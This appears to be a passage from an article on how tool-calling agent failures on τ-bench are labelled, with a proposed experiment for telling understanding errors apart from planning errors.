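Part of the disagreement is about how errors are labelled. In one τ-bench failure, the user wanted a less bright lamp that preferably ran on an AC adapter, and GPT-4o chose the wrong one. The researchers counted this as a wrong argument, but the model had failed to work out which lamp the user wanted. Sierra describes voice agents that mishear one letter of a confirmation code, after which the login fails. The error appears in the log as a well-formed call with a wrong value, but more training on schemas would not fix it. The share of failures labelled "wrong value" is therefore larger than the share that better slot filling alone could fix.

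The strongest current models already write most simple calls to everyday functions correctly, so understanding probably matters more for them than writing better calls. Better calls would still help small models a lot, as well as models that work with complicated business software.

A developer can find out which applies to a system by adapting the experiment from Barres and colleagues, who also tested agents that received the correct sequence of calls in advance. The developer takes about 50 failed tasks and runs each one several times in three ways: unchanged, with the user's full wishes in the first message, and with the correct order of functions but no arguments. The unchanged runs show how many failures disappear by chance. If the full message helps most, the agent should ask more questions or keep better track of the conversation. If the order helps most, the system needs better planning.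 Tasks that still fail with either change most likely involve wrong values or a misread policy, and the developer can usually tell which from the log.
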